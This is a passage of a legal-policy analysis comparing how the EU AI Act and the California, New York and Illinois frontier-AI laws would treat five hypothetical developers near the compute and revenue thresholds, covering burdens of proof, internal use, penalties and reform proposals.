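The EU has no coverage dispute with Dogwood, because both estimates are far above 10^25. Dogwood notifies the Commission, reports 9.5 × 10^25 and takes on the systemic-risk duties. Under the guidelines' 30% tolerance, Dogwood's figure is consistent with a total of up to 1.24 × 10^26. The outsiders' figure is slightly higher, so the Commission might ask how Dogwood made its estimate. It doesn't need to settle whether the model is above 10^26, because Dogwood's duties are the same either way.

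In the states, the outcome depends on that question, and Dogwood answers it first and in private. It concludes that its model isn't a frontier model and publishes nothing. An attorney general then has to prove a total above 10^26. Dogwood is wrong if its count is about 5% too low, and right only if the outsiders' estimate is at least 30% too high. But Dogwood counted from its own logs, and the outsiders probably worked from press reports and satellite pictures, so the state needs the logs.

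Both estimates could also be correct. The EU method lets developers leave out recomputation, the calculations they repeat to save memory. If Dogwood repeated all it could, its chips performed about four operations for every three it counted. Its count of 9.5 × 10^25 would then become 1.27 × 10^26, almost exactly the outsiders' estimate. A judge would have to decide whether the repeated operations count under a state law that doesn't mention them.

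Dogwood would probably meet none of the state duties while the case ran. If it lost, it would owe penalties for not publishing the required documents from the start, subject to the time limit for each claim. New York and Illinois could open a hearing on its failure to register. Normally the agency would bear the burden of proof and a court would review the result.

### Elm: a model that never leaves the company

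The EU's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The guidelines quote the Act's definition of this, "the first making available" of a model in the EU. A company makes a model available when, as part of its business, it supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU. The definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In its FAQ, the European Commission tells companies to notify the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". If Elm's engineers use the model only to test software and summarise research, Elm probably has no duty to notify.

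The guidelines treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market. These are uses in "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service" to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would cover Elm if its staff in Madrid used the model to rank job applicants, or if a payment service it sold in Europe relied on the model to detect fraud. Elm could object that it has supplied the model to nobody. The Commission could answer that recital 97 exempts purely internal use only when it is neither essential to a product or service for others nor harmful to people's rights. The Commission has the better argument for the fraud system. A harder case would be a company that uses its model to write most of the code for a product it sells in Europe.

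Elm first decides whether its internal use counts under the Act, and the Commission would have to show that it does. The Commission probably can't avoid this by designating the model, because it can designate only general-purpose models that meet the Act's definition. Elm has no systemic-risk duties until it releases the model or changes its use. EU courts would settle any disagreement.

California's law applies much earlier. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", whether or not they release it. With $1 billion in revenue, Elm is a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework that covers internal use, including how it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal risk assessments. It doesn't have to publish a transparency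 report because it hasn't deployed the model.

The same definition applies in New York if the model is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Legislature. The law therefore applies even if Elm trained the model elsewhere, as long as a team runs it from a Manhattan office. The Illinois General Assembly attached a similar condition to registration but specified no link to the state in the section on frameworks and audits, so a court would have to decide what link those duties require. In all three states, the attorney general would have to prove the compute and revenue, most likely with an employee's help.

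### The results in one table

| Developer and regime | Result | Who decides first, and when | Who must prove what | Duties during the dispute | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, EU | Within the law unless it rebuts the presumption | Alder, at the planning stage | Alder: the model isn't among the most advanced | All | Commission, then EU courts |
| Alder, three states | Outside | Alder, when it counts | State: over three times Alder's total | None | Nobody, unless the state investigates |
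| Birch, EU | Outside until designated | Commission, probably after release | Commission: capabilities or impact equal to the leaders' | Only the ordinary ones | EU courts; Commission after six months |
| Birch, three states | Outside | Birch, when it counts | State: a total it can't reach | None | Nobody, unless the state investigates |
| Cedar, EU | Within the law | Cedar, at the planning stage | Cedar: an exception it will hardly establish | All | Commission, then EU courts |
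| Cedar, three states | Frontier developer; large only if sales within the group count | Cedar, each January | State: revenue above $500 million | The lighter ones | Courts; first an agency hearing over registration in New York and Illinois |
| Dogwood, EU | Within the law on either estimate | Dogwood, at the planning stage | Neither side: coverage isn't in dispute | All | Commission, on the method of counting |
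| Dogwood, three states | Depends on the logs and on what counts | Dogwood, in private | State: more than 10^26 operations | None in practice | Courts; first an agency hearing over registration in New York and Illinois |
| Elm, EU | Probably outside while use is purely internal | Elm, when it chooses the use | Commission: the use amounts to placing on the market | None in practice | EU courts |
| Elm, three states | Within the law, given a link with New York or Illinois | Elm, when training begins | State: compute, revenue and, where needed, the link | Framework and summaries of internal risk, if Elm accepts that it is covered | Courts; first an agency hearing over registration in New York and Illinois |

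### Which mistakes each design makes

The EU's low threshold tends to include models that may be harmless, such as Alder's, and the rebuttal process exists to exempt them. The EU also wrongly leaves out models that the Commission hasn't found, such as Birch's, and models that stay inside a company, such as Elm's. The Commission can correct its mistake about Birch without new legislation, but for Elm it may have to wait until the company's plans change.

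The states are more likely than the EU to miss models. They miss Birch's by design, and they miss Dogwood's if its count is wrong and nobody investigates. But they also cover some harmless models. Suppose a company uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations on a training run that goes badly and produces a model that performs worse than free alternatives. The company could argue in the EU that its model isn't among the most advanced, but under the state laws it is still a frontier model, and the company must publish a transparency report if it releases the model.

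Regulating a harmless model by mistake costs its developer little under most state laws, because most state duties are to publish and report documents. EU duties include testing the model and reducing its risks, so the same mistake costs more there. This partly justifies why the EU has a rebuttal process and the states don't. It doesn't justify the states' inability to add a model like Birch's, since a transparency report would also cost Birch very little.

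### Who pays for a mistake, and for how long

When a law covers a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary compliance. If, as in the earlier example, the duties cost €1 million a month and the Commission takes four months to accept a rebuttal, Alder pays €4 million, which is about 1.5% of its annual revenue but would be 0.2% of Dogwood's. The cost is much higher if the Commission wrongly rejects Alder's arguments, because the Act gives Alder no express way to reopen the question and the duties can last as long as the model does.

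When a law misses a dangerous model, people outside the company bear most of the risk. Customers also lose information that would help them choose between products. Companies that comply are at a disadvantage because they spend money on safety work that a competitor avoids. In New York and Illinois, they also cover the share of the register's costs that the competitor would have paid.

A developer can shift its EU duties to another company. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market isn't the provider if a customer brings the model there anyway. If Alder excluded the EU and a Berlin company built Alder's model into a product for European customers, the Berlin company would become the provider. It would have to notify the Commission of a model it didn't train, and it might not know how much compute Alder had used.

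How long a mistake lasts depends on who has to correct it. Cedar's revenue can be out of date for at most a year. Birch might stay free of the EU duties for about six months after a tip, if the Commission follows the timetable sketched earlier, but a tip could take any length of time to arrive. Dogwood's mistake could last longest. Suppose it releases its model in March 2028 and the model stays on the market for 18 months. If California serves a subpoena in September 2028 and Dogwood resists for as long as the property companies in the Baldwin case did, the state would get the records in about April 2032. By then the model would have been off the market for two and a half years, and the time limit for penalties under SB 53 might have passed.

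### Accepting coverage in one place and denying it in another

Alder can truthfully tell the Commission that its model is over the EU threshold and tell California that it is under the state one. Elm can accept the state duties and deny the European ones without contradiction. Cedar's EU notice is more awkward, because a figure of 1.2 × 10^26 is good evidence of a frontier model, though not of revenue.

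Dogwood is in the most delicate position because its working papers may be inconsistent with its silence in the states, especially if they record how many operations it left out under the EU method. Its EU notice is consistent with that silence, since it reported 9.5 × 10^25 operations. Dogwood can reasonably explain that the laws count operations differently, but doing so would mean admitting the larger number.

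Contradictory positions are harder to defend between states, because the compute and revenue tests are nearly the same. A developer that registers in New York but not in Illinois would need to show that its model has no link with Illinois, or rely on Illinois's different wording about training that has only begun. A cautious company could register in New York while stating in writing that it does not accept that registration is required.

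A court judgment would affect later cases more than a filing would. If a California court found that Dogwood's model took more than 10^26 operations, New York could probably use that finding against Dogwood, which would already have had its chance to contest it. If Dogwood won in California, New York could still argue that the model crossed the threshold, because it wasn't a party to the first case. Dogwood would have to win three times to stay outside all three laws, and a single loss could decide the compute question everywhere in the United States. That gives it a strong reason to settle the first case without admitting how many operations the model took.

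Most large developers won't get into this position, because following a single national policy is cheaper than arguing separately in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers offer the same models across the country. The exceptions will be companies near a threshold, because for them it is worth arguing that the laws don't apply.

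### Published comparisons and proposals to mix the designs

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) compares the two thresholds and concludes that the higher American one regulates fewer models. That is right for Alder, but a law with a higher threshold can still cover a model that EU law leaves out, as happens with Elm. The firm also describes 10^25 as the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but the guidelines use 10^23 as the indicator for that category and 10^25 for systemic risk. The EU therefore regulates many more models than the comparison implies, most of them lightly.

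The law firm cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If one in twenty of those 200 were close enough to the threshold to dispute, the states would face ten cases like Dogwood's and have no official list of the developers involved. The projection also weakens the argument that these companies are too prominent to hide.

According to the same article, a recent Trump administration executive order on frontier models leaves the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. The director would set it, as the Commission can in the EU, but without the EU's formal process for amending it. The regime is voluntary, so a developer that disagrees can stay out.

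In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written before the states passed their laws, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler examined how EU and US regulators use compute. They argue that compute works best as a first filter. Crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer study, such as tests of the model, but shouldn't alone determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. The EU comes closer to this than the states, because it requires notification and then lets the Commission look at the individual model. But it also imposes the full set of systemic-risk duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold, so Alder must meet them before anyone has studied its model closely. A version closer to their proposal would require Alder to notify the Commission and cooperate with testing, and would delay the expensive duties until the Commission had seen the results. Unless the Commission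 had a short deadline, Alder would again have an incentive to submit weak arguments to gain time.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, using a test such as spending on AI research and development. Dogwood and Elm would probably be covered without anyone counting operations, and Dogwood couldn't escape by adjusting its method. Birch might still fall outside, because distillation costs little. Disputes would also shift to the developers' accounts, and as with the FRONTIER Act's spending test, outsiders would struggle to check which costs belong to AI.

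Legislators could also combine parts of the existing laws. A state could keep its threshold of 10^26 operations, add the reporting rule suggested earlier for California, which starts at 5 × 10^25, and let an agency designate smaller models that match the leading ones. Alder would still have no obligations, and Dogwood would have to report its total operations. The agency could designate Birch, but it would need staff who can test models and defend the decision in court, and none of the three states has built an office for that.

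New York might try to add the reporting requirement without new legislation. Its Act lets DIGIT, the office that keeps the register, consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A company with a model trained using 6 × 10^25 operations would object that the Act applies only to frontier models, so the office can't regulate a developer that has none. The objection is strong. A rule limited to companies already registered would be easier to defend but wouldn't cover Dogwood.

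The EU could instead raise its threshold to the state laws' 10^26 operations, which the Commission can do by delegated act. Alder would no longer have to notify or prove anything. Dogwood would stop notifying, which would create a problem for the EU as well. But the Commission, unlike an attorney general, could still designate Dogwood's model for its capabilities without proving how many operations went into it.
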